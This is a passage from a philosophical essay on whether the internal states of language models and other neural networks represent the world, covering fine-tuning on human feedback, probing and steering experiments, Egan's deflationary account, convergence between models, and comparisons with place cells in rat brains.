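Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about fine-tuning on human feedback. Raters compare a model's answers, often with instructions to prefer truthful ones. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the truth of an answer depends on the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and that it fails by the standard of its training when it produces a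 false one.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion, because raters, unlike training on prediction, can mark an answer down for being false.

But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they approve 100 answers, of which 90 are true and 10 repeat a popular myth. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would predict all 100 approvals, while one that tracked the truth would predict only 90, so training favours the state that tracks belief where the two differ. The reward model adds another step between the language model and the world, because it too receives only text. While the language model is learning from the reward model's scores, there may be nobody checking its answers against anything.

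Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the child whose teacher corrects her about elms is in much the same position. The teacher can be wrong, and we still think the child learns about elms rather than about the teacher's opinions. This reply is reasonable if the raters usually know the subject or look things up, but much weaker if they choose whichever answer sounds more confident.

Grindrod (2024) raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He finds it odd that fine-tuning on feedback, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has any meaningful states. Pre-training, the initial training to predict text, is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive, and GPT-3 was already impressive without such fine-tuning.

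The oddness alone is a weak objection to a historical theory, as the swamp network showed. A more important question is whether fine-tuning changes the particular states we want to explain. If a model already names the capital of Poland correctly every time, none of its answers is rewarded more than another for accuracy, so training puts little pressure on the states behind them to change. Those states would survive fine-tuning without having been selected by it. To show that fine-tuning gave a state a new function, researchers would need to find that it strengthened the state, or the model's reliance on it, because this made answers more accurate.

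### Prediction, tests and actions

Pre-training alone might be enough for a language model to represent the world in some cases, since a state can acquire the further function of tracking something in the world as a means of predicting text. The clearest example Coelho Mollo and Millière give is Othello-GPT's encoding of the board, which tracks discs rather than words even though the model received only a list of moves.

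Grindrod doubts that prediction can supply functions of this kind. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model could still learn to predict new text very well.

A model can predict text well without having states about a world beyond the text. But to someone who had never heard of Othello, a list of moves would look like a language that refers to nothing. The process that produced the text matters because training can favour states that track it, if tracking it is the best way to predict the text.

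The process that produces ordinary writing includes both the world and the people who describe it. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a text by someone with poor knowledge of geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to include a likely mistake, or it might go straight from the style of the text to the words such a person would use. Both methods could predict the text well, so we can't infer which one the model uses just from knowing that its task is prediction.

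Developers also train models on problems whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning seems to apply better here than to human feedback, because code that merely looks right can fool a rater but will fail a good test. If a state helps the model track whether a list is sorted, and training strengthens that state because sorted lists pass the tests, then its function concerns what the code does rather than what people say about it.

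That function is only as precise as the tests. If they never include a list with repeated numbers, training rewards a state that tracks correct sorting and one that tracks sorting without repeats equally. Passing tests on code also gives no function to the model's states for Warsaw. Checking answers against a written key brings back the problem of human error, because training then rewards answers that match the key's mistakes.

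Actions can provide a more direct check. In an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020), an agent explored a virtual room and received the name of each object it looked at, such as "dax". It then got a reward only if it successfully followed instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the virtual objects, since its training depended on what it did with them.

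### Maps made from text

Some researchers try to connect language models to the world in another way, by finding an arrangement of internal states that matches an arrangement of things. In a rat's brain, for example, the connections between certain cells match the layout of the places where those cells are active, and the rat may use this match to plan a route.

A structural correspondence is a mapping f from internal states to things that preserves a relation:

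R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

R is a relation between the states a and b, and S is a relation between the things they map to. Suppose a model's states for Lisbon, Madrid and Warsaw have the values 2, 3 and 6 along some direction. If R is "has a lower value than" and S is "is west of", the order of the states corresponds to the order of the cities from west to east.

They also correspond to the cities' alphabetical order. Adding Athens would separate these two possibilities, but other correspondences would always remain, because almost any set of things has some relation among its members that matches the pattern. Williams therefore argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task.

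He divides this into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the states. If neurons differed in colour, their shades might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the states match the thing in question. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

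#### Cities and dates

Language models contain internal states that correspond to features of the world. Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that several models encoded the coordinates of cities and countries better than chance, and that larger models did so more accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to read locations and dates from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia.

Activity along a certain direction also followed the order of dates, so a prompt that mentioned an event produced a value between those for earlier and later events.

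Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, used such information. They pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its real coordinates, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer helped a little.

Williams finds this suggestive but points to two gaps. Chen and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were true, but both models had learned only by prediction, so on his view their success depends on whether an answer is probable. They also didn't test the rival possibility that the models' representations correspond to the statistics of words. People often mention nearby cities together, so a map of which names occur together would look somewhat like a map of the world.

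The damage from pushing activations away may also have been unrelated to geography, since the altered values may have been abnormal. The improvement from pushing them closer is harder to explain this way, but it was small.

The later experiments that swapped representations of countries inside Claude models didn't compare real geography with word statistics either, although those models had been trained to do much more than predict text.

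#### Warsaw or "Warsaw"?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some language models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector to their activations. When the researchers added the same vector to a model's activations for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, but the successes are evidence that later layers respond to a relation between activations.

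The relation might still be between words. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it at first. The answer "Warsaw" would then be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

He proposes an experiment on countries whose capital is not the city most often associated with them. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a layer so that its states more closely match either the real capitals or the word associations, and see which change improves the model's performance more. They should measure performance by the probability the model gives to what people actually write if it was trained only on prediction, and by whether its answers are true if it was trained to be truthful.

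This experiment could rule out simple word associations, but the states might still represent what people say about capitals rather than the facts. People write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and as long as they are right, any adjustment that brings the states closer to the facts would also bring them closer to what people say.

The same is true of someone who has learned all her geography from an atlas. If the atlas puts a village in the wrong place, we say she is wrong about the village, even though she has the atlas right. We say this because she uses what she has learned to find places and answer questions about them. So even when we find a correspondence, we still have to ask about function. Williams himself uses a model's training history to decide what counts as success.

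### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

Grindrod thinks we should look at a model's words instead of its internal states. When a chatbot writes "Aristotle", the word might refer to Aristotle just as it does when a student writes it, because both are using a name that other people have established.

Grindrod develops this idea using Gareth Evans's account of names. Some people, the producers, deal directly with the named person or thing and can add new information about it. Others, the consumers, rely on the information that producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can all use it to refer to him. He suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use.

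One objection is that a speaker must intend to use the name as others do, and a model may have no intentions. Evans himself required an intention to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to drop part of Evans's account. Grindrod also offers an alternative based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which doesn't require a particular mental state behind each meaningful use of a word. On her theory, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and listeners, and this history gives the word its meaning. A language model might be continuing that history, unlike an ant that happens to trace "Aristotle" in the sand, because the model learned from it when and why people use the word.

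This is a plausible account of why a model's output can mean something, but it doesn't give content to the model's internal states. A photocopy of a page about Aristotle is about Aristotle, but nothing inside the photocopier represents him. Grindrod requires more than copying. He excludes a program that picks each word using only the previous word, because the reasons people use a word play no part in the program's choices. But an internal state could respond to those reasons without being about Aristotle.

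The meaning of the output also cannot explain the experiment with spiders and ants. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, so the state's meaning could not have come from a written word.

### A model of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as a tool that, like a map, represents something for its users. He argues that norms of appropriate use determine what such a tool represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it in Brussels, because that person is misusing it.

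On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Its makers define the class by filtering the training data, for example to remove insults, and by fine-tuning the model to act as a helpful assistant. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the user imagines an exchange that meets the makers' standards.

Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that language models represent the world directly. First, their tokens are often fragments of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired", and these fragments don't stand for parts of the world. Second, developers train the models on text, not on data from the things the text describes. Third, developers call them models of language.

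The argument from tokens is weak, because letters don't stand for parts of the world either, yet we can use them to write about it. The name "language model" is also poor evidence of what a model does after several further stages of training. The argument from training data is more serious, but it repeats the original difficulty, and the Othello experiments show that a network trained on lists of moves can track something other than the lists.

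Ruyant's emphasis on norms may even count against his conclusion. If a model's makers instruct raters to prefer true answers, then truth is part of what makes a text appropriate, so the standard for the model's output depends on the world.

His view concerns what the whole model represents for the people who use it. He accepts that parts of a model may resemble the structure of a language, but he doesn't think this makes the model represent it. His account therefore assigns no content to the states that guide the model's own processing. A state could track the capital of Poland to guide that processing even if the proper use of the whole model were to produce appropriate text.

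### Pictures, sound and robots

Many recent models learn from images and sound as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, and its task would be to predict how those records continue.

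Photographs depend on people in a different way from text, even though someone decides where to point the camera and which pictures to keep. Someone can describe a unicorn without seeing one, but can't take an ordinary photograph of one. The photographer's beliefs also have little effect on the pattern of light that reaches the camera. A recording of rain captures sound in the same way, whereas a recording of someone talking about rain captures only the voice in that way.

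Images give a model more direct information about the world, but its states still need a suitable function to refer to the world. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this training to give it functions that concern the world, so they consider it a worse candidate for referential grounding than a text-only model trained with human feedback.

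This seems to underestimate CLIP. A caption is a person's judgement about what a picture shows, just as a rating is a person's judgement about whether an answer is good, and either may be careless. If raters can connect a model to the facts, caption writers should be able to connect one to dogs. CLIP's training rewarded states that responded to dogs when the captions mentioned dogs, much as labels did for the dog unit.

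Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily help it represent the world either. In the SayCan system, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moved the robot. The language model didn't learn from whether the robot brought the apple, so the robot's successes and failures couldn't give the model's states any new functions.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's own position and sequences of actions. They think training preserves some states because they help the robot achieve a particular result. This is clearest when the robot learns from its own successes and failures. If it learns only to copy recorded movements, training rewards it for matching the recording, and the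 result matters only because the demonstrator was trying to achieve it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which part of a system has the content when a language model works with search tools and external memory. Suppose Poland has just moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and a chatbot with web search is asked for the capital. Its weights still make "Warsaw" the likelier answer, but it finds a news report and answers "Kraków". A state that formed before the search may have misrepresented the capital, and a later one may have represented it correctly. To explain the answer, researchers would have to specify which state they meant and whether the content belonged to the language model or to the whole system.

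## Are the representations real, or a useful way of describing a network?

A state in a network might represent Warsaw or what people write about Warsaw. Some philosophers think which one it represents depends on both the network and what the person asking wants to explain.

One question is whether the vehicles exist. For example, does a language model's activation space really contain a direction that has the effects researchers claim? A separate question is whether there is a fact about what that direction represents that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

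Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with a machine that adds. One mapping, f_R, groups the machine's physical states into types, such as all the states that count as the numeral 2. Another mapping, f_I, assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if, whenever states of types s₁ and s₂ together cause a state of type s₃,

f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂)

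Here f_R picks out the vehicles and f_I gives their contents. Someone could be sure the vehicles exist and cause one another in this pattern, and still think the numbers are only our way of describing them. Egan is a realist about vehicles in this sense. She compares them to genes, which biologists pick out by grouping chemical structures according to what they do.

### The case for realism about content

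Realists take talk of representation literally. They think representations are "genuine components of the mind, comparable to maps" (Orlandi 2026, *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*).

Realists mainly argue that the content of a system's states explains why the system succeeds or fails. On Shea's version, a system succeeds because its states stand in real relations to things in the world and its later processing exploits those relations. Othello-GPT, for example, finds legal moves because its encoded board matches the actual positions of the discs. That match existed before anyone trained a probe to find it. Orlandi adds that if assigning contents to a system's states lets us predict its behaviour, we should ask why the assignment works. The realist's simple answer is that the states really have those contents.

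An opponent can accept that the match exists and helps to explain the moves. The dispute is over whether relations like this one determine a single content independently of our interpretation.

In 1983, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we should believe in an unobservable entity once we can use it to produce predictable effects on something else. His example was an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons.

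Interpretability researchers do something similar when they steer a model by changing its activations. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023), who used probes to find directions associated with the truth of a statement. Moving the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

This is a good reason to believe that the directions exist, but a weaker reason to believe that they represent truth. Holding a lit match near a thermostat will reliably turn off the heating, whether or not the thermostat represents the temperature. If most of the true statements in an experiment are also widely believed, a direction for "widely believed" would produce much the same effects as one for "true".

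A more detailed pattern of effects, such as the one produced by swapping "spider" for "ant", can rule out some of these alternatives. But someone who thinks content is just a useful description can predict the same effects, so steering can't settle whether content is anything more than that.

### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks it is not. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, makes three claims:

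- Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
- The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for some practical or explanatory purpose.

She divides an explanation in cognitive science into two parts. The theory proper covers the mathematical function a system computes, the algorithm and structures it uses, and relevant facts about its surroundings, including which of the system's states reliably occur with which outside conditions. She argues that this is enough to explain why the system succeeds. Content belongs to a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand, such as seeing where things are. The gloss also helps researchers keep track of what is happening inside the system, and can guide their search for the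 mechanism.

Egan limits which glosses are acceptable. We could interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index, for example, only if they tracked the market, which would require a causal connection to it. The system must also use the states in a way that helps explain the ability in question. These constraints leave several options, and we choose between them according to our purpose. We might say that a frog's state represents flies if we want to explain the frog's place in its environment, but "small dark moving thing" might be better if we want to explain how its visual system works.

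Whether a network's response is a mistake depends partly on what the network is being used for. A unit might fire for dogs and also for foxes seen at dusk. If a biologist is using the network to count dogs, the unit misrepresents the fox. But the same response may be correct for an engineer who wants to know which patterns of pixels activate the unit.

Orlandi objects that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. It also doesn't matter that the same state could have meant something else in another system. For example, an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context.

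The barometer example answers Egan's second claim well, because a property can be real without being essential. Being a parent, for instance, is a real property of someone who might never have had children. The example helps less with the frog, where several contents fit the same state in the same animal. A realist may have to accept that the real content of the frog's state is less precise than the words we use for it.

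### A network whose mathematics we know

Neural networks are a useful test of Egan's account because developers know every weight and every calculation. If they still need representational content to explain what a network does, they can't be using it as a placeholder for mathematics they haven't discovered.

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin thinks adversarial examples are such a case. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, sometimes by changing a single pixel, so that a network misclassifies them with high confidence. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Facchin points out that adversarial examples surprised researchers who already knew what function their networks computed.

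The surprise is weak evidence, because people can know a formula without knowing all its consequences. Some of the explanation is just arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and we change each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The total change is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the sum rises by 5. A rise from −2.5 to 2.5, for example, could increase the probability of a label from about 8% to about 92% under the function σ used in linear probes. Deep networks are more complicated, but this shows, without referring to representational content, how tiny changes can add up to a large one.

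Facchin's better argument is based on adversarial examples that transfer between networks. An image that fools one network will often fool another in the same way, even if their weights and designs differ. He argues that if the errors are the same but the numbers inside the networks are different, the numbers can't explain the errors.

But networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function, so they may be similar at a more abstract mathematical level. According to Facchin, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this similarity by proposing that networks rely on properties of images that do help identify the right label but become unreliable after a slight alteration. Facchin thinks this brings content back in, since the properties are meant to capture our ordinary idea of a feature. However, a correlation between pixel patterns and labels is the kind of fact that Egan includes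 in the theory proper. Facchin also notes that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training data, but different sets of dog photographs could easily contain the same correlations.

Another explanation relies more clearly on content. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people shown adversarial images could predict which label a machine would choose at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks fail to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A plush tiger, for example, looks like a tiger but doesn't appear to be one.

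If this turned out to be the best explanation of the errors, Egan would have to show that the theory proper could replace it. Facchin doesn't claim that it is the best, so although his case casts doubt on explanations that stop at individual weights, it doesn't show that content is more than a gloss.

### Can realism stop at the vehicles?

Egan's position would be unstable if we couldn't identify vehicles without already assigning them contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists can't identify them otherwise. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something they have chosen, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They then revise the vehicle and the content together. Mace and Roskies think this makes content part of the science, and that Egan must either accept realism about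 content or give up realism about vehicles.

Interpretability researchers often work the same way, since they must choose a property before training a probe for it. But once they find a direction, they can write it down as a list of numbers and measure its effects without mentioning the property. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be purely causal, but they object to ignoring how scientists arrived at it. Egan can reply that scientists may need an idea to discover a mechanism even if that idea is not part of how the mechanism works.

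A different threat is that the same device can be interpreted as computing different mathematical functions. Facchin describes a device with two symbols, @ and #, that outputs @ only if both inputs are @. It computes "and" if @ means "true", but "or" if @ means "false". He also notes that anything we can interpret as adding 7 and 9 to get 16 can also be interpreted as combining Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth US presidents, to get Lincoln, the sixteenth. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, says that Egan has yet to show how her realism about computation survives such cases.

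Egan's best reply is probably to compare these numbers to a temperature scale, as she does in the book. According to Orlandi, Egan holds that saying an object is at 20°C describes a real property of the object by its place on a scale, without implying that the object contains the number 20. Likewise, the causal pattern in Facchin's device is the same whether we call it "and" or "or".

One could still ask why the vehicles should be called representations if their content explains nothing. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflated notions of content undermine the main reason for positing representations. Ramsey would presumably say that Egan has described causal relays. Egan accepts that what remains may look like relays, and thinks a successful explanation should have this result. Similarly, biochemists explained life without finding a special life force in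 living things.

Chirimuuta replies in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* that if scientific explanations may refer only to causal processes, leaving representation out of them doesn't show that it is any less real. This seems right, because Egan shows that we can describe a system completely without mentioning content, not that there are no facts about content.

### Between realism and fiction

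Coelho Mollo (2020), in *Deflationary Realism*, looks for a position between these two. He thinks scientists took a model of how people use public representations, such as maps and sentences, and extended it to cognitive systems. The model is idealised and fits those systems only partly, but it can still describe something real, much as physicists can explain real gases by treating their molecules as points without size.

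The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 idea of real patterns is another option. Facchin illustrates it with the ways of asking someone to open a window, such as saying it, writing an email or making a gesture. These have little in common physically, and we would miss what unites them if we ignored their meaning.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing everything, even if the shorter description contains some errors. Suppose a language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb in 1,000 sentences. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits. If "the model represents the subject's number and makes the verb agree" is right in all but 20 cases, someone who has the sentences needs only that rule and about 200 bits to list the exceptions, at 10 bits each. The saving doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. But two people might prefer different patterns,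 one simpler and the other more accurate, and Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact about which is right.

Fictionalists treat representations as a convenient fiction, much as a teacher might describe electrons as tiny planets. Sprevak has explored this view of neural representations without endorsing it. Fictionalists don't have to explain how a state gets its content, because on their view it has none. Their main difficulty is explaining why some of these fictions are so useful for prediction. Egan says her own view isn't fictionalist, because the physical states she counts as representational vehicles have causal powers that fictional objects lack.

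These positions differ on when it is a mistake to say that a state represents dogs. Coelho Mollo's answer is inferred from his general view.

| Position | Does the state have content whatever our interests are? | When is "it represents dogs" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | The system doesn't exploit a relation between the state and dogs |
| Deflationary realism | Approximately | The state is too unlike a public representation for the comparison to explain anything |
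| Real patterns | Yes, though several descriptions may be equally good | The description is no better at predicting behaviour than a simpler one or a plain list |
| Egan's account | No | The state doesn't track dogs, or another content suits the explanation better |
| Fictionalism | No | It is never literally true, but it is a bad fiction if it leads to false predictions |

### Do networks converge on reality?

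If many networks independently developed the same representations, a realist might take this as evidence that the networks were discovering something. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that the activations of different models became more alike as the models grew larger and more capable, across architectures and even between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They explained this by proposing that all the models are approximating the same underlying reality.

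Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may use different axes or have different numbers of units. They compare the similarities between inputs instead. If f(x) is the activation vector that a network produces for input x, its kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, such as

K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Suppose one network gives a dog the vector (1, 0), a wolf (0.8, 0.6) and a car (0, −1). Another gives them (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The vectors are all different, but both networks have a similarity of 0.8 between dog and wolf, 0 between dog and car, and −0.6 between wolf and car. They are perfectly aligned. One simple measure of alignment is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

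A(f, g) = ΣK_f K_g / √(ΣK_f² × ΣK_g²)

where each sum covers every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the evidence for convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, they proved that larger models create more chances for accidental correlations, which can make the models look more aligned than they are.

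Size alone can raise such a score. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and each produces d independent random numbers, centred on zero, for each of n inputs. Their average alignment on the measure above is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.09 for layers of 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000 units. The score rises because random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables each input is similar to itself and to almost no other input. Researchers can check for this by shuffling one network's inputs and measuring how much alignment remains.

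When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effect of size, many of the reported similarities disappeared. They took the more modest similarities that remained as evidence that models converge on local structures relevant to their tasks. They call this an Aristotelian view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

Even perfect alignment between networks wouldn't determine what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that alignment only compares patterns of similarity, so it can't solve the disjunction problem. If two networks both respond to dogs and to foxes at dusk, their alignment doesn't show whether both mistake the foxes for dogs or both represent a category that includes the foxes. Adversarial examples that transfer between networks also show that networks can agree on wrong answers, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

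A less ambitious explanation for the remaining convergence is that models may develop similar structures because those structures are useful for similar data. That would be an interesting fact about learning, and compatible with every position in the table.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asks which view of structure machine learning researchers assume. She distinguishes structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, from structural idealism, the view that people impose structures for their own purposes. Her other two categories are the view that only structures exist and the view that objects exist but are defined by their positions in a structure. She classified three of five influential papers as structural idealism, one under each of the other two categories, and none as structural realism.

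Five papers classified by one person are weak evidence about the field. They also don't include the paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which sounds like structural realism. A deeper problem is that Culcu counts an emphasis on architecture and training as a sign that researchers regard structures as imposed. Training can produce a structure that nobody chose and that exists whether or not anyone describes it.

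### What would a researcher do differently?

A researcher who wants to detect when a language model writes something it represents as false needs to know whether one of the model's internal states tracks truth or popular opinion. She therefore has to test that state on myths that many people believe. A realist would want this test because truth and popular opinion are different contents. Egan would want it because a state that tracks opinion isn't fit for the researcher's purpose. A fictionalist would want it to find out which fiction predicts better.

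Egan and a realist who thinks that function determines content would disagree about when to stop investigating a state in a network. Suppose a researcher has established everything that activates the state and everything it affects, and two descriptions of what it represents still fit. For Egan, she can choose whichever suits her purpose, as long as she says what that purpose is. The realist might go on to examine the training data and earlier versions of the network. That would be worth doing on either view if it helped her predict where the state would fail on new inputs. If it didn't, only the realist would have a reason to continue.

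Giving up realism about vehicles would matter more, because researchers would have no reason to look for a single list of a model's features.

If models converge on enough of the same structure, researchers could study a state in one model and expect to find something similar in the next, instead of starting again with each release. They can check this by testing whether findings from one model correctly predict the effects of interventions on another, without having to decide whether the shared structure mirrors reality.

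## How does the case for networks compare with the case for brains?

Interpretability researchers borrowed representational explanation from the study of brains, where scientists still argue about what a representation is. It would be unfair to hold networks to a higher standard than brains, so a good way to judge the case for networks is to compare it with the case for place cells, one of the strongest in neuroscience.

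### What the case for place cells rests on

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mostly when the rat is in a particular place. One cell might fire in the north-east corner of a box and another near the middle of the south wall. By recording enough of these cells, researchers can work out where the rat is. Poldrack (2020) points out in *The physics of representation* that neighbouring place cells don't necessarily respond to neighbouring places, so although the cells' firing corresponds to the rat's location, their arrangement in the tissue doesn't form a map.

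This correlation alone would make place cells representations only in the loosest of Baker and colleagues' three senses. Ramsey could still call the cells relays. Two other kinds of evidence strengthen the case.

The first is replay, in which a rat's place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence while it pauses or rests, in the same order as if it were running along a route. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded from rats that had learned which of 36 wells in an open arena would contain food. Before a rat set off for that well, its cells often fired in an order that traced a path there from its current position. The rat hadn't yet reached the places along the path, so the cells could not have been responding to them.

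Replay looks much more like consulting a map than like relaying a signal, although it is less clear what the rat uses it for. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay in their task reflected places the rats had visited rather than the choice they were about to make. This fits better with replay helping to store memories than with it helping to plan.

The other evidence comes from altering the cells' activity. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted the short bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs, and their rats got worse at a task that required remembering where they had just been. This shows that the bursts matter for the task, but interrupting a burst also disrupts anything else that happens during it.

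Robinson and colleagues (2020) ran a more specific test. They trained mice to lick for a reward at a certain point in a virtual corridor, and identified place cells that were active there. When they used light to activate a few of these cells while a mouse was elsewhere in the corridor, the mouse tended to lick as if it had reached the reward. This is the closest brain equivalent of replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a language model, because the researchers predicted what the animal would do from what the cells supposedly stood for. But the result would be much the same if the cells stood for "reward here" instead of a location.

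### How neuroscientists decide what a cell represents

Neuroscientists often begin by looking for whatever makes a cell fire most. Poldrack explains why this isn't enough. A photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates V1, the early visual area, but that result alone doesn't show whether V1 detects landscapes, edges or even images on computer screens. Researchers therefore test simpler parts of the stimulus separately.

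Such tests don't always settle the matter. In 1997, Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that a region at the base of the brain specialises in faces, because it responded more to faces than to other objects. Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also responded to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. Perhaps the region handles any category in which a person has learned to tell similar members apart, and it responds to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on them. Other researchers showed that they could tell from activity in the same region whether a person was viewing cats, scissors or chairs. The problem of the dog unit and the foxes at dusk therefore also arises in a part of the brain that neuroscientists have studied for decades.

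One way to separate properties that tend to occur together is an encoding model, which estimates how much each of them contributes to a cell's firing. Suppose a place cell fires 10 times a second in one corner of a box and twice a second elsewhere, whichever way the rat is facing. In a recording of 100 seconds, the rat spends 40 in the corner facing north, 10 in the corner facing south, 10 elsewhere facing north and 40 elsewhere facing south. The cell then averages 8.4 spikes a second when the rat faces north and 3.6 when it faces south, so it seems to respond to direction. A model with both properties,

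rate = β₀ + β₁ × corner + β₂ × north

gives β₁ = 8 and β₂ = 0, which correctly assigns the whole effect to the corner.

Poldrack describes a study of this kind by Engelhard and colleagues (2019), who recorded dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze. The neurons responded to a much wider range of things than earlier theories had predicted. However, an encoding model, like a probe, can only test for properties that someone has put into it. If a neuron responds to the smell of cheese in a corner, and the model includes location but not smell, researchers will wrongly attribute the response to location.

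Poldrack also argues that brains and artificial networks both contain representations that meet Ramsey's challenge. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible images of that size has about 3.7 million digits. No system could memorise a response to each one. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves adaptively must have internal states that systematically reflect the structure of the world.

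This argument is strong against look-up tables but weaker against relays. A chain of relays could respond to edges, then to shapes, then to cats, and so reflect much of the world's structure. The argument also doesn't establish which states represent what, as the dispute about faces shows.

### What researchers mean by the word

Most researchers who study the brain think it represents things, but they are much less sure about particular cases. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers around the world. Each participant read about four imaginary experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), six descriptions of the brain activity: that it represented the faces,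 was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

The experiments varied in ways that should matter to someone with a precise concept of representation:

| What varied | Effect on whether scientists said the activity "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
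| The area was or wasn't shown as part of a larger network that used its response | No detectable effect |

In the fourth experiment, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less so, which is unsurprising since many of them think that representing requires the possibility of error.

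On average, the scientists agreed that the brain responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them. But in the first experiment, their average answer to whether it represented the faces was "neither agree nor disagree", and most answers were close to that midpoint. Yet when Favela and Machery asked whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority said yes.

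Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign, such as smoke indicating fire. They suggest scientists might make the concept more precise or stop using it.

The results may be less damaging than they sound. Richmond (2023) notes in a commentary on the survey that participants had only short descriptions. If all they know is that a neuron fires when a person sees a face, "neither agree nor disagree" seems like a sensible answer, because the neuron might have no effect on anything. The third experiment is harder to explain away, since evidence that other areas used the response should have made people more confident. But participants read about connections to a larger network, not about what happened when someone altered the area. And a single response to a house could be random noise, which few people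 would call a misrepresentation.

#### Is the ambiguity a fault?

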